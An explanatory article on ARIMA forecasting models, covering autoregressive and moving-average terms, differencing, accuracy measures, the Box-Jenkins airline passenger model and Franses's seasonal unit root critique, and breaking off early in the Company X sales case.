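# ARIMA models and their seasonal, regression and GARCH extensions: how they forecast and where they fail

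## What an ARIMA model is

An ARIMA model is a statistical model that forecasts a series of numbers from the series' own past. The letters stand for autoregressive integrated moving average. "Autoregressive" refers to past values of the series and "moving average" to past forecasting errors. "Integrated" refers to differencing, a preliminary step that removes drift by replacing each value with its change from the previous period. Three small whole numbers specify the model. An ARIMA(p,d,q) model uses p past values and q past errors of a series that has been differenced d times.

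The statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins made these models a standard method with their 1970 book *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control*. Firms use them to forecast sales and demand, and economists use them to forecast prices, output and employment. The basic method requires only the past values of the series, not a theory of what drives it. This makes it easy to apply, but its forecasts depend on past patterns continuing.

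### Errors, autocorrelation and stationarity

A time series is a sequence of observations in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as monthly sales, daily exchange rates or yearly sunspot counts. Below, y(t) stands for the value in period t.

The error e(t), also called the innovation, is the part of y(t) that the model could not predict one period ahead. ARIMA models assume that the errors are white noise, meaning they have mean zero, constant variance and no correlation with one another. Repeated throws of a die, minus their average, behave this way, and past throws don't help predict the next one.

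Most real series have some correlation with their own past. The autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between the series and the same series k periods earlier. Part of it may be indirect. If each month's sales resemble the previous month's, sales two months apart will be correlated even if nothing links them directly. The partial autocorrelation at lag k leaves out what the periods in between already explain. In *Notes on nonseasonal ARIMA models*, Robert Nau of Duke University (2014) defines it as the coefficient on the oldest value when y(t) is regressed on its previous k values.

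A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. On a graph, such a series looks roughly horizontal, with constant variance and no pattern predictable far ahead (*ARIMA models*, University of New Mexico lecture slides). Sales that grow every year are not stationary, and neither are ice-cream sales that peak every July.

The backshift operator B is shorthand for taking the previous value of a series, so By(t) = y(t−1) and B²y(t) = y(t−2). The change from one period to the next, y(t) − y(t−1), is then (1 − B)y(t).

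### Past values

The autoregressive part goes back to the British statistician Udny Yule and his work on the sunspot record. In *On a Method of Investigating Periodicities in Disturbed Series*, Yule (1927) proposed the picture of a swinging pendulum that boys pelt with peas. Each hit changes the pendulum's motion and so affects every later swing. Earlier analysts had mostly looked for a perfectly regular wave with random measurement errors on top, each of which affects only one reading.

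Yule simulated the pendulum by computing each value from the two before it and adding a random disturbance from dice throws. The curve was smooth, but its waves lasted anywhere from 8.57 to 11.29 intervals, although the underlying period was exactly 10. He thought the sunspot numbers for 1749–1924 resembled this curve. His first equation fixed one coefficient in advance, as pendulum theory required, and gave a cycle of 10.08 years, shorter than the usual estimate of just over 11. He then decided that this assumption was needlessly narrow and that it was better to regress each value on the ones before it.

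That regression is the autoregressive model of order p, or AR(p):

y(t) = c + φ1 y(t−1) + φ2 y(t−2) + … + φp y(t−p) + e(t)

Here c is a constant and the φ's are coefficients that the analyst estimates. The simplest case is an AR(1). If its mean is 100 and its coefficient is 0.7, the constant is the mean multiplied by one minus the coefficient, 100 × 0.3 = 30, and the equation is y(t) = 30 + 0.7 y(t−1) + e(t). If the last observed value is 110, the next forecast is 30 + 0.7 × 110 = 107, because the best guess for a future error is zero. The second forecast uses 107 in place of the missing observation, which gives 30 + 0.7 × 107 = 104.9, and the third is 103.4. Each step removes 30 per cent of the remaining distance from 100, so the forecasts approach the mean.

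With a coefficient of 1 and no constant, the equation becomes y(t) = y(t−1) + e(t), a random walk. The series has no mean to return to, so the forecast stays at 110 for ever. The two models also differ in how fast uncertainty grows. The table includes 95 per cent prediction intervals (ranges that should contain the future value 95 times in 100), assuming normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5.

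| Periods ahead | AR(1), coefficient 0.7 | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107.0 ± 9.8 | 110 ± 9.8 |
| 2 | 104.9 ± 12.0 | 110 ± 13.9 |
| 3 | 103.4 ± 12.9 | 110 ± 17.0 |
| 10 | 100.3 ± 13.7 | 110 ± 31.0 |

In the AR(1), an error of 10 today adds 7 to the next value, 4.9 to the one after, and soon almost nothing, so the forecast interval stops widening. In the random walk, an error of 10 shifts every later value by 10.

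An AR(1) is therefore stationary only if its coefficient lies between −1 and 1. With more past values, the condition involves all the coefficients together, but it still requires the effect of any one error to die away. *ARMA Models*, a chapter of an online university textbook, states the general condition using the polynomial 1 − φ1B − … − φpB^p. When B is replaced by a number z, the polynomial must not equal zero for any real or complex z of absolute value 1 or less. A zero at z = 1 is called a unit root, and the random walk has one.

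### Past errors

Eugen Slutsky, a statistician in Moscow, arrived at the moving-average half of the model by adding up random numbers. *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937), the English version of a 1927 Russian paper, uses the last digits of numbers from a government lottery. Slutsky took running sums of ten digits at a time. Although the digits had no pattern, the sums rose and fell in waves. He plotted a stretch of them beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877 to show the likeness.

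The waves appear because nearby sums share digits. Two neighbouring sums have nine of their ten digits in common, so their correlation is 0.9. Sums two places apart share eight digits and have a correlation of 0.8, while sums ten places apart share none and have a correlation of zero. The lottery experiment shows that a series can look cyclical without an underlying cycle, but it does not prove that business cycles arise this way.

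A moving-average model of order q, or MA(q), is a weighted version of the same construction:

y(t) = c + e(t) + θ1 e(t−1) + θ2 e(t−2) + … + θq e(t−q)

A moving-average model combines past errors, which can't be observed directly, so the analyst has to work them out from the data. The name is slightly misleading, because the model doesn't average past observations as a smoothed sales chart does, and its weights need not add up to one and may be negative. For an MA(1), the next forecast is the mean plus θ1 times the latest error, and all forecasts further ahead equal the mean.

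The plus signs before the moving-average terms in this equation are a convention. Current software such as MathWorks' *Moving Average Model* uses them, but Box and Jenkins used minus signs, and some textbooks and programs still do. A moving-average coefficient of 0.6 in their notation is −0.6 here. Autoregressive coefficients are the same in both notations.

Autoregressive and moving-average series are hard to tell apart by eye. *ARMA Models* compares an AR(1) with coefficient 0.5 and an MA(1) with coefficient 0.9. Their graphs look alike, and both have an autocorrelation of about 0.5 at lag 1. At lag 2, however, the autocorrelation is 0.25 for the AR(1) and zero for the MA(1). In general, the autocorrelations of an MA(q) are zero after lag q, while those of an AR(p) fade gradually and its partial autocorrelations are zero after lag p. Analysts who choose p and q by hand look for these cut-offs,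 though chance correlations make them harder to see in a short series.

Moving-average terms have their own condition, invertibility. An MA(1) with coefficient 0.5 has the same autocorrelations as one with coefficient 2 (0.4 at lag 1, zero after that), so analysts cannot use the autocorrelations to choose between them. By convention, they choose the coefficient between −1 and 1. The reason is that the equation, without its constant, can be rearranged as e(t) = y(t) − θ1 e(t−1), so the analyst calculates each error from the one before, starting from a guess for the first. The effect of a wrong first guess halves at every step with a coefficient of 0.5 and doubles with a coefficient of 2. Invertibility therefore means that more distant observations count for less and less in calculating the current error. For a general MA(q), the polynomial 1 + θ1B + … + θqB^q has to meet the same test as the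 autoregressive polynomial.

### Combining the two

Putting both kinds of term in one equation gives the ARMA(p,q) model:

y(t) = c + φ1 y(t−1) + … + φp y(t−p) + e(t) + θ1 e(t−1) + … + θq e(t−q)

The case for this form rests on a theorem that Herman Wold published in 1938. Fuleky explains in *A Brief History of Time Series Econometrics* that any stationary series with mean zero is the sum of a part that is perfectly predictable from the series' infinite past and a weighted sum of present and past errors. The weighted sum may have infinitely many weights, too many to estimate from 150 months of sales, but an ARMA model approximates them with a few coefficients. The AR(1) above, for instance, has one coefficient and is equivalent to an infinite moving average with weights 0.7, 0.49, 0.343 and so on.

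The theorem guarantees that a suitable linear representation exists, but a short sample may not reveal it, and extra terms can do harm. The model y(t) = 0.5 y(t−1) + e(t) − 0.5 e(t−1) looks like an ARMA(1,1), but the AR and MA terms cancel and the series is white noise. Nau advises business forecasters to avoid mixing AR and MA terms except in special cases, and finds that p + q rarely needs to exceed 3.

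### Differencing

ARMA models apply to stationary series, and most business series are not stationary. Box and Jenkins had in mind series with no fixed mean, in which one stretch looks much like any other apart from its level and perhaps its slope. *Linear Nonstationary Models*, a chapter in the fourth edition of their book, gives examples that include stock prices and the temperature of a chemical process with its controls disconnected. The changes in such a series may be stationary even though its values are not.

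Differencing a random walk leaves its errors, which are white noise. Differencing a steady trend, such as 100, 103, 106, 109, leaves a constant, 3. If the slope itself wanders, the series may need differencing twice. Seasonal patterns require differencing against the same season a year earlier and a second set of terms, which are introduced in the airline-passenger case.

An ARIMA(p,d,q) model is an ARMA(p,q) model for the series after d rounds of differencing. In backshift notation:

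(1 − φ1B − … − φpB^p)(1 − B)^d y(t) = c + (1 + θ1B + … + θqB^q) e(t)

The factor (1 − B)^d takes out d unit roots. Consider y(t) = 1.5 y(t−1) − 0.5 y(t−2) + e(t). Its two coefficients add up to 1, which is the mark of a unit root, and subtracting y(t−1) from both sides gives

y(t) − y(t−1) = 0.5 [y(t−1) − y(t−2)] + e(t)

This is an AR(1) for the changes, or an ARIMA(1,1,0). To forecast, one predicts the changes and adds them to the last value, which is the "integration" in the model's name. If the last two values were 100 and 104, the next two predicted changes are 2 and 1, so the forecasts are 106 and 107, and later ones level off at 108.

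Too much differencing also causes problems. Differencing white noise doubles its variance and creates an autocorrelation of −0.5 at lag 1. Differencing a stationary AR(1) adds the term −e(t−1) to its equation, a moving-average coefficient of −1 that makes the model non-invertible. *ARIMA Models*, from the same textbook as *ARMA Models*, describes two tests that help decide whether to difference. The Dickey–Fuller test assumes a unit root unless the data provide strong evidence against one, while the KPSS test starts by assuming stationarity. Using only the Dickey–Fuller test leads to differencing in doubtful cases, because a short or noisy series seldom provides strong evidence against a unit root.

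The choice of d matters most for long forecasts. With d = 0, they settle at the mean. With d = 1, they level off if the model has no constant term and follow a straight line if it has one. With d = 2 and no constant term, they follow a straight line whose slope depends on recent data, and the prediction intervals widen very quickly.

Nau shows that the data may give little help in choosing between models. He fitted several models to 150 weeks of simulated sales. A model with d = 1, a constant and one past value had a typical one-week error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 1.38 units, and a model with d = 2 and one past error had a typical error of 1.37. In their long-range forecasts, the first model extended the average trend of the whole period, while the second extended the recent trend and had much wider intervals. A forecaster can use either model for next week's sales,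 but forecasting next year's requires deciding whether the long-run trend is constant, which can't be determined from the one-week errors.

### The link to exponential smoothing

Several simple forecasting methods are ARIMA models. ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant is a random walk, and adding a constant gives it drift. The most useful case is ARIMA(0,1,1), which gives the same forecasts as simple exponential smoothing, a method common in stock control.

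Exponential smoothing corrects the last forecast by a fraction α of the error it made:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual value − old forecast)

The ARIMA(0,1,1) equation is y(t+1) = y(t) + e(t+1) + θ e(t). The future error e(t+1) has an expected value of zero, so the forecast is y(t) + θ e(t). The actual value y(t) equals the old forecast plus its error e(t), so the new forecast is the old forecast plus (1 + θ) e(t). This is exponential smoothing with α = 1 + θ.

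Suppose θ is −0.6, the old forecast was 50 and the actual value is 55. The error is 5, so the ARIMA forecast is 55 − 0.6 × 5 = 52. Exponential smoothing with α = 0.4 gives the same forecast, 50 + 0.4 × 5 = 52. Applied repeatedly, the rule gives a weighted average of all past values, with weights of 0.4 on the latest, 0.24 on the one before, then 0.144, and so on. If θ is zero, the latest value gets all the weight and the model is a random walk again. When θ is close to −1, the forecast hardly responds to new data.

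The equivalence extends to other exponential smoothing methods whose components are added together, but *ARIMA Models* notes that versions in which the season or the error multiplies the level have no ARIMA counterpart. Some ARIMA models also have no exponential smoothing counterpart. Even when a simple method is a special case of ARIMA, a fitted ARIMA model can forecast worse in practice, because the analyst must choose p, d and q and estimate the coefficients from limited data.

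### From theory to a working method

Yule, Slutsky and Wold had worked out the theory by 1938, but few people could use it. Estimating moving-average coefficients takes repeated trial calculations, and computers that could do them at an affordable price arrived only in the mid-1960s, according to *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1997). Box and Jenkins then turned the theory into a procedure. They gave guidelines for making a series stationary, showed how to choose p and q from the autocorrelations and partial autocorrelations, and provided computer programs.

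Their procedure is a cycle of identification, estimation and checking. The analyst chooses a candidate model, estimates its coefficients, and checks whether the residuals, the errors left over after fitting, resemble white noise. If they do not, the analyst chooses another model and repeats the steps. The engineering firm's sales case illustrates this procedure.

According to Fuleky, the Box-Jenkins method appealed to economists because it started from the correlation over time within a series. The large economic models of the time started from a theory and many equations, and their builders treated that correlation as a nuisance to correct afterwards. Several studies in the 1970s found that Box and Jenkins's single-series models could forecast better than the large ones, and the method became popular among academics. White-noise residuals show that a model fits the past, but Makridakis and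 Hibon point out that forecasting with it also requires assuming that the structure of the series will stay the same.

### Measuring forecast accuracy

Forecasters can test that assumption by forecasting data that played no part in choosing or fitting the model. They set aside the last part of the series (the test data), fit the model to the rest (the training data), and compare its forecasts with the test data to measure out-of-sample accuracy. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* warns that residuals are a poor substitute for this test, because a model with enough coefficients can fit chance patterns in the training data that will not recur.

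A forecast error of 20 units is hard to judge without a benchmark, and two simple forecasts are commonly used for this. The naive forecast repeats the last value, which is also the best forecast for a random walk. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season a year earlier, so the forecast for next July's sales is last July's sales. A model is not worth fitting if it cannot beat these forecasts on new data.

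To average errors over many series, forecasters need a measure that does not depend on the units. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, with each error taken as a percentage of the actual value. It is easy to explain to managers, but an error of 10 units counts as 5 per cent when sales are 200 and as 50 per cent when they are 20. When sales are zero, MAPE is undefined because it requires dividing by zero.

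Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, showed that such breakdowns are ordinary. One of their examples was the monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, with no sales at all in some months. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

MASE = average absolute error of the forecasts ÷ average absolute error of one-step naive forecasts on the training data

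The divisor is zero only if the training data never change. A MASE of 2 means the errors are on average twice as large as those of the naive method on the training data. In an example from Hyndman's *Forecasting in R* course slides, the average absolute error on the test data is 29.98 and the divisor is 39.43, so the MASE is 0.76. For seasonal series, many forecasters calculate the divisor from the seasonal naive method instead.

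A forecast can have a MASE above 1 and still be better than the naive forecast, because the divisor comes from naive forecasts one period ahead, and predicting eighteen months ahead is harder. At that distance, a model may score 1.5 while the naive forecast scores 2. A fair comparison uses forecasts of the same periods made from the same starting point.

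## Airline passengers, 1949–1960: the seasonal model

Box and Jenkins developed their seasonal model around monthly counts of international airline passengers, in thousands, from January 1949 to December 1960. Textbooks still use the series, and *Seasonal Model for the Airline Series*, a worked example from the statistical software maker SAS, lists all 144 values. Traffic grew from 1.5 million passengers in 1949 to 5.7 million in 1960. It peaked every July or August and dropped sharply by November. Box and Jenkins's model reproduces both the growth and the yearly pattern with only two coefficients.

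### Logarithms and two kinds of difference

The seasonal swings grew along with the traffic. In 1949 the July total was 148 and the November total 104, a gap of 44. In 1960 the totals were 622 and 390, a gap of 232. The ratio of July to November changed much less, from 1.42 to 1.59. An ARIMA model adds errors of constant variance, so it suits a series whose swings stay about the same size. Natural logarithms help because they turn equal ratios into equal differences. A change of 0.05 in the logarithm is a change of about 5 per cent in passengers, whether the total is 100 or 600. (The engineering firm's sales case covers how to choose such a transformation.) From here on, y(t) is the logarithm of the passenger total.

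The ordinary difference, y(t) − y(t−1), is roughly the month's growth rate. It removes the upward drift but leaves the seasonal pattern, since traffic still rises every June and falls every September. The seasonal difference, y(t) − y(t−12), is the growth since the same month a year earlier. It removes a repeating pattern, but yearly growth was itself uneven, with a long stretch of low values in 1958. Box and Jenkins therefore took both differences:

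(1 − B)(1 − B^12) y(t) = [y(t) − y(t−1)] − [y(t−12) − y(t−13)]

The result is each month's growth minus growth in the same month a year earlier. Log traffic rose by 0.029 in January 1960 (from 405 to 417) and by 0.066 in January 1959 (from 337 to 360), so the value for January 1960 is −0.037. Each value needs data from 13 months back, which leaves 131 of the original 144.

### Why the monthly and yearly terms multiply

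A seasonal ARIMA or SARIMA model has two sets of terms. In the notation (p,d,q)(P,D,Q)m, the first bracket gives the number of ordinary past values, differences and past errors, as before. The second bracket gives the same three numbers for terms spaced m periods apart, with m = 12 for monthly data. The seasonal naive forecast is the simplest example, a (0,0,0)(0,1,0)12 model without a constant. In general:

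φ(B) Φ(B^m) (1 − B)^d (1 − B^m)^D y(t) = c + θ(B) Θ(B^m) e(t)

Here φ(B) and θ(B) are the ordinary autoregressive and moving-average polynomials, and Φ(B^m) and Θ(B^m) are their seasonal counterparts, which contain only powers of B^m.

The reason for multiplying the polynomials appears in Box, Hillmer and Tiao (1978), in *Analysis and Modeling of Seasonal Time Series*. Suppose an analyst looks only at Januaries and links each one to the Januaries before it, then does the same for every other month. For the airline series, the yearly model is

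(1 − B^12) y(t) = (1 + ΘB^12) u(t)

The errors u(t) from this model will not be white noise. If January's traffic was unexpectedly high for a January, February's is likely to be high for a February. So u(t) needs a month-to-month model of its own:

(1 − B) u(t) = (1 + θB) e(t)

Substituting one equation into the other gives the product of the two:

(1 − B)(1 − B^12) y(t) = (1 + θB)(1 + ΘB^12) e(t)

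This is the (0,1,1)(0,1,1)12 model, which forecasters call the airline model after this series. A 2004 US Census Bureau paper, *Generalizations of the Box-Jenkins Airline Model with Frequency-Specific Seasonal Coefficients*, describes it as the most widely used ARIMA model for seasonal data.

The autocorrelations of the differenced series support this choice. Under the airline model, only those at lags 1, 11, 12 and 13 differ from zero, and those at lags 11 and 13 equal the product of the other two. The sample autocorrelations, computed in SAS, are −0.34 at lag 1, −0.39 at lag 12 and 0.15 at lag 13. The product of the first two is 0.13, close to the value at lag 13. The match is worse at lag 11, where the autocorrelation is only 0.06, and at lag 3, where it is −0.20 but the model implies zero.

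SAS estimated θ at −0.396 and Θ at −0.613 by least squares, with the moving-average terms written with plus signs. The error variance was 0.00136, so the standard deviation of the errors is 0.037, or about 3.7 per cent of a month's traffic. Tests found no clear autocorrelation in the residuals. In a later edition of the example, SAS used maximum likelihood instead and obtained −0.402 and −0.557. The two estimates of Θ differ by 0.056, which is less than one standard error, so the 131 values do not determine Θ very precisely.

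Adding an autoregressive term brings no benefit here. Stoffer, in *ARIMA Models in R*, first included one, but its coefficient was 0.20 with a standard error of 0.25, so the true value could easily be zero. The fit without the term gave the same estimates as SAS's maximum-likelihood fit.

Multiplying out the airline model, with coefficients rounded to −0.40 and −0.61, gives an equation for the next value:

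y(t) = y(t−1) + y(t−12) − y(t−13) + e(t) − 0.40 e(t−1) − 0.61 e(t−12) + 0.24 e(t−13)

The coefficient at lag 13 is the product of −0.40 and −0.61, so it needs no separate estimate.

### Forecasting 1960

Without its error terms, the equation is a rule that a manager could apply by hand. It multiplies the previous month's total by the growth between the same two months a year earlier. For January 1960, that gives 405 × 360/337 = 433. The error terms correct for unusual values in the months the rule uses.

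NAG's *G13AHF*, the documentation of a forecasting routine from the Numerical Algorithms Group, contains the numbers for a full calculation. It starts from December 1959 and uses slightly different coefficients, −0.327 and −0.626. Four numbers go into the January forecast:

- the logarithm of the December 1959 total, 6.0039
- the growth from December 1958 to January 1959, 0.0660
- the error for December 1959, 0.0125
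- a combined error from a year earlier, 0.0443, which is the error for January 1959 minus 0.327 times the error for December 1958.

The forecast is

6.0039 + 0.0660 − 0.327 × 0.0125 − 0.626 × 0.0443 = 6.0381

which is the logarithm of 419. The actual total was 417. Most of the correction from 433 to 419 comes from the last term. January 1959 had been surprisingly strong, and the model carries only part of that surprise over to the next January.

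The February forecast starts from the January forecast of 6.0381. Log traffic fell by 0.0513 from January to February 1959, and the combined error for February 1959 was −0.0070. The forecast is 6.0381 − 0.0513 + 0.626 × 0.0070 = 5.9912, or 400,000 passengers, against an actual 391,000. Forecasts for later months follow the same steps.

Over the whole of 1960, NAG's forecasts have a MAPE of 2.8 per cent. The seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the totals of 1959, has a MAPE of 10.0 per cent, but it leaves out growth. A stronger benchmark raises every 1959 total by 12.4 per cent, the growth from 1958 to 1959. Its MAPE is 3.0 per cent, so the airline model was barely more accurate than this benchmark in 1960.

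Box and colleagues explain the forecasts in terms of exponential smoothing. The model first makes a crude forecast, an exponentially weighted average of recent months. It then adds a seasonal correction, an exponentially weighted average of the errors of similar crude forecasts for the same month in earlier years. With the SAS estimates, the latest month gets a weight of 0.60 in the crude forecast and the latest year gets 0.39 in the seasonal correction, so the level adapts within a few months while the seasonal pattern takes years to change. The forecasts made from any single month form a straight line plus twelve seasonal adjustments, and the line and the adjustments both shift as new data arrive.

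### From one shock to a prediction interval

To find how uncertain a forecast is, one has to know how long a surprise lasts. Suppose that every past value and error is zero, that one error of size 1 occurs in month t, and that no others follow. The expanded equation then gives the effect on each later month:

- Month t: the effect is 1.
- One month later: last month's value contributes 1 and its error −0.40, which makes 0.60.
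- Two to eleven months later: the equation repeats the previous month's value, so the effect stays at 0.60.
- Twelve months later: the previous month contributes 0.60, the same month last year contributes 1, and its error contributes −0.61, which makes 0.99.
- Thirteen months later: 0.99 + 0.60 − 1 + 0.24 gives 0.83.

If traffic in one July is 10 per cent above forecast, the model's forecasts rise by about 6 per cent for the next eleven months and by nearly 10 per cent for the following July. The July forecast rises more because the model attributes part of the excess to the general level of traffic and part to July itself.

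These effects are the shock weights, usually written ψ0, ψ1, ψ2 and so on, with ψ0 = 1. A forecast h months ahead misses every shock that occurs between now and then. The most recent of those shocks has had no time to fade and counts in full, the one before it has the weight ψ1, and the oldest has the weight ψ(h−1). Because the errors are uncorrelated, their variances add:

variance of the forecast error, h months ahead = σ² (1 + ψ1² + … + ψ(h−1)²)

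where σ² is the one-month error variance. Twelve months ahead, the sum is 1 + 11 × 0.60² = 4.96. The weight of 0.99 plays no part yet, because even the oldest of the missing shocks is only eleven months old when the forecast month arrives. Two years ahead, the sum is 13.6.

With normally distributed errors, a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the forecast. One month ahead, this distance is 1.96 × 0.037 = 0.072 on the log scale. Twelve months ahead, it is √4.96 = 2.23 times as large, or 0.161. In passenger numbers, the one-year interval runs from 15 per cent below the forecast to 17 per cent above it, and the two-year interval from 23 per cent below to 31 per cent above. Both extend further above the forecast than below it because they are symmetric on the log scale.

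NAG's routine calculates the weights the same way, by putting a single error of 1 into an otherwise empty series. Its slightly different coefficients make shocks last longer, with weights of 0.67 instead of 0.60, and its intervals are a little wider. The table shows some of its results converted to thousands of passengers.

| Month of 1960 | Forecast | 95 per cent interval | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
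| January | 419 | 389–451 | 417 |
| March | 467 | 422–517 | 419 |
| July | 619 | 538–713 | 622 |
| December | 452 | 378–541 | 432 |

March is the only month of the year outside its interval. Easter is a likely reason. It fell on 29 March in 1959 and 17 April in 1960, so some holiday travel probably moved from March to April. A model that compares each March with the previous one cannot account for that shift.

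The forecasts in the table are converted directly from logarithms, which makes them medians, so the actual total should be above the forecast as often as below it. The average is slightly higher, because a rise in the logarithm adds more passengers than an equally likely fall of the same size removes. To forecast the average, SAS adds half the forecast variance to the logarithm before converting it. This adjustment raises NAG's December forecast from 452 to 454. It is larger for volatile series and distant months, where the variance is greater. The ends of the interval need no adjustment.

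The calculation also assumes that the model is correct, that its coefficients are known exactly and that future shocks resemble past ones. The last assumption failed badly for air travel in 2020. Because the calculation ignores these sources of error, its intervals tend to be too narrow. The forecasting competitions measured how often such intervals contain the outcome.

### Thirty-six forecasts that were all too high

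When Box and Jenkins's model is used to forecast 36 months of the airline series, every forecast is too high. Franses (1991), in *Seasonality, non-stationarity and the forecasting of monthly time series*, took this as a sign that the model might be wrong. His own version, fitted to the first nine years, also overestimated traffic in every month from January 1958 to December 1960, by about 7 per cent on average.

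Franses doubted that the airline series needed seasonal differencing, which is right for a seasonal pattern that drifts but not for one that is fixed. If the pattern is fixed, each month has its own constant average growth, and an unusual July has no bearing on later Julys. If it drifts, an unusual July permanently changes what to expect of later Julys, and over many decades the peak could even move to another season. Seasonally differencing a series with a fixed pattern is overdifferencing, the same mistake as differencing a series that is already stationary.

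The algebra shows how much the seasonal difference assumes:

1 − B^12 = (1 − B)(1 + B + B² + … + B^11)

The factor 1 − B has an ordinary unit root, which makes shocks to the level permanent. The long factor has eleven seasonal unit roots, which correspond to cycles that repeat from one to six times a year and make shocks to the seasonal pattern permanent. A forecaster who takes both differences therefore assumes thirteen unit roots. Two of them are ordinary, so the forecasts extend recent growth, as with d = 2.

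Franses's alternative model takes only the ordinary difference. It adds a constant and eleven dummy variables, each equal to 1 in its own month and 0 otherwise. Together, these give every month its own average growth. Short-run autoregressive or moving-average terms describe what remains.

He first checked whether an analyst would notice the wrong choice. He simulated 100 series for each of two fixed seasonal patterns, one of which resembled the airline data. He then fitted a model with both differences, which was wrong by construction, to 120 months of each series and tested the residuals for autocorrelation over 12 lags. At the 10 per cent significance level, the test missed the error in 69 of the 100 series with the airline-like pattern and in 64 of the 100 with the other. It missed the error even more often when run over 24 lags.

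For the series that passed, he forecast the next 36 months and counted how often the actual value was above the forecast. With a good model, he expected the count to be between 12 and 24 about 95 per cent of the time. Many counts fell far outside that range, in both directions, so the wrong model could produce forecasts that were too high, or too low, for many months in a row.

That range is too strict because it is based on independent errors, whereas all 36 forecasts start from the same month and share the same early shocks. For a random walk with symmetric errors, 36 forecasts from one starting point all fall on the same side of the actual values about 19 per cent of the time, even when the model is correct. A run of 36 forecasts that are too high is therefore much weaker evidence against the airline model than it looks.

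### Testing for seasonal unit roots

Franses also tested the seasonal unit roots directly by extending a method that Hylleberg, Engle, Granger and Yoo published for quarterly data in 1990. The test regresses the seasonal difference on filtered versions of the series' past. Each filter removes all the unit roots except one, or one pair that belongs to the same cycle. If the remaining root is in the data, the coefficient on that filtered series is zero, so the analyst can reject the root when the estimate is clearly different from zero. Ordinary significance tables do not apply when unit roots may be present, so Franses simulated the critical values.

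On the first nine years of airline data, a joint test rejected ten seasonal unit roots, with a statistic of 15.3 against a 5 per cent critical value of 4.45. A separate test rejected the eleventh, which corresponds to a two-month cycle. The ordinary unit root was not rejected, since its statistic was −2.25 and rejection required a value below −3.24. These results favour taking an ordinary difference and including monthly dummies. Franses reached the same conclusion for Dutch industrial production and, less firmly, for new car registrations in the Netherlands.

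He then compared the two models' forecasts of the last 36 months of each series. The errors are root mean squared errors on the log scale, so 0.08 is about 8 per cent.

| Series | Error, both differences | Error, monthly dummies | Forecasts too high, both differences | Forecasts too high, monthly dummies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers | 0.081 | 0.079 | 36 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Dutch industrial production | 0.051 | 0.044 | 3 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
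| Dutch car registrations | 0.280 | 0.148 | 31 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

The dummies nearly halved the error for car registrations and reduced it moderately for industrial production. Each result comes from a single starting month, so a different three years might have given a different margin. Still, differencing by habit is clearly risky, because both kinds of model had passed the usual residual tests on all three series.

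For the airline series, the dummies hardly helped. The model with dummies came closer in 25 of the 36 months, but its largest error was bigger, and it still overestimated traffic in 32 months. A slowdown in growth explains both models' overestimates better than the seasonal difference does. Annual traffic grew by an average of 14 per cent a year from 1949 to 1957, but by only 3 per cent in 1958 and by an average of 9 per cent a year from 1957 to 1960. Both models extended past growth, and neither had any information that could have been used to predict the slowdown.

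If the seasonal pattern were completely fixed, seasonal differencing would make the seasonal coefficient Θ equal to −1, just as needless ordinary differencing adds a moving-average coefficient of −1. For the full airline series, the two estimates of Θ are −0.61 and −0.56, with standard errors of about 0.08. Estimates near −1 behave irregularly, so the standard errors are only a rough guide, but the gap suggests that the seasonal pattern changed over the twelve years, as does the growing ratio of July to November traffic. *A model selection procedure for time series with seasonality* (Franses, 1993) later used the autocorrelations of the airline model's moving-average terms as the basis for a simpler way to choose between fixed and drifting seasons.

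A seasonal pattern can also stay fixed for years and then jump, for instance when an airline adds a summer timetable. *Mean shifts, unit roots and forecasting seasonal time series* (1997) compared forecasts for three macroeconomic series in which tests had indicated seasonal unit roots, meaning that the seasonal pattern drifts. Allowing for jumps in the monthly averages could still improve the forecasts, so a test that finds drift does not show which model will forecast best.

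## An engineering firm's sales, 1965–1971: fitting and checking a model

An engineering firm known only as Company X asked statisticians at the University of Bath to forecast the monthly sales of one of its products up to a year ahead. Chris Chatfield and D. L. Prothero applied the full Box-Jenkins cycle to the firm's 77 monthly figures, from January 1965 to May 1971, and published the results in 1973. Their model passed its checks, but they thought its forecasts were far too high. The paper started a dispute with Box and Jenkins over whether the method or its users were at fault. Prothero's doctoral thesis, *Box-Jenkins seasonal forecasting* (1975), covers the analysis in more detail and revises some of its conclusions.

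Sales peaked every November and reached their low point between April and June. They also grew fast, from 298 in November 1965 to 895 in November 1970.

### Identification

The gap between May and November sales widened from 262 in 1965 to 706 in 1970, so Chatfield and Prothero took logarithms, as Box and Jenkins had done for the airline series. When they plotted the logarithms separately for each calendar month, the twelve lines were roughly straight and parallel, which suggested steady growth and a stable seasonal pattern. The low point of the first year was a little too low, but they saw no need to try another transformation.

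Chatfield and Prothero compared autocorrelations to decide how to difference the series. The autocorrelations of the logarithms had a strong twelve-month cycle, as did those of the month-to-month changes. Seasonal differencing alone removed the cycle but left a run of positive autocorrelations followed by a long run of negative ones, a sign that the series still drifted. After both differences the autocorrelations died away quickly, so Chatfield and Prothero used both, which left 64 values. Below, w(t) is this differenced series, (1 − B)(1 − B^12) y(t).

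The next step was to find a model with autocorrelations similar to those of w(t). The table compares the autocorrelations of w(t) with those of the chosen model, using rough coefficients that make the two match at lags 1 and 12.

| Lag | Company X | Chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| 10 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| 11 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 12 | −0.36 | −0.36 |

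Over the first three lags, each autocorrelation is about −0.6 times the one before, which is the pattern of an AR(1) with a negative coefficient. The autocorrelation is large at lag 12 but small at lag 24, which points to one seasonal past error. The result is a (1,1,0)(0,1,1)12 model:

w(t) = φ w(t−1) + e(t) + Θ e(t−12)

The match is poor at lag 11, where the sample value is twice what the model implies. Adding a term at that lag would have taken the model outside the standard seasonal form, and Chatfield and Prothero decided it was not worth the complication.

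### Estimation

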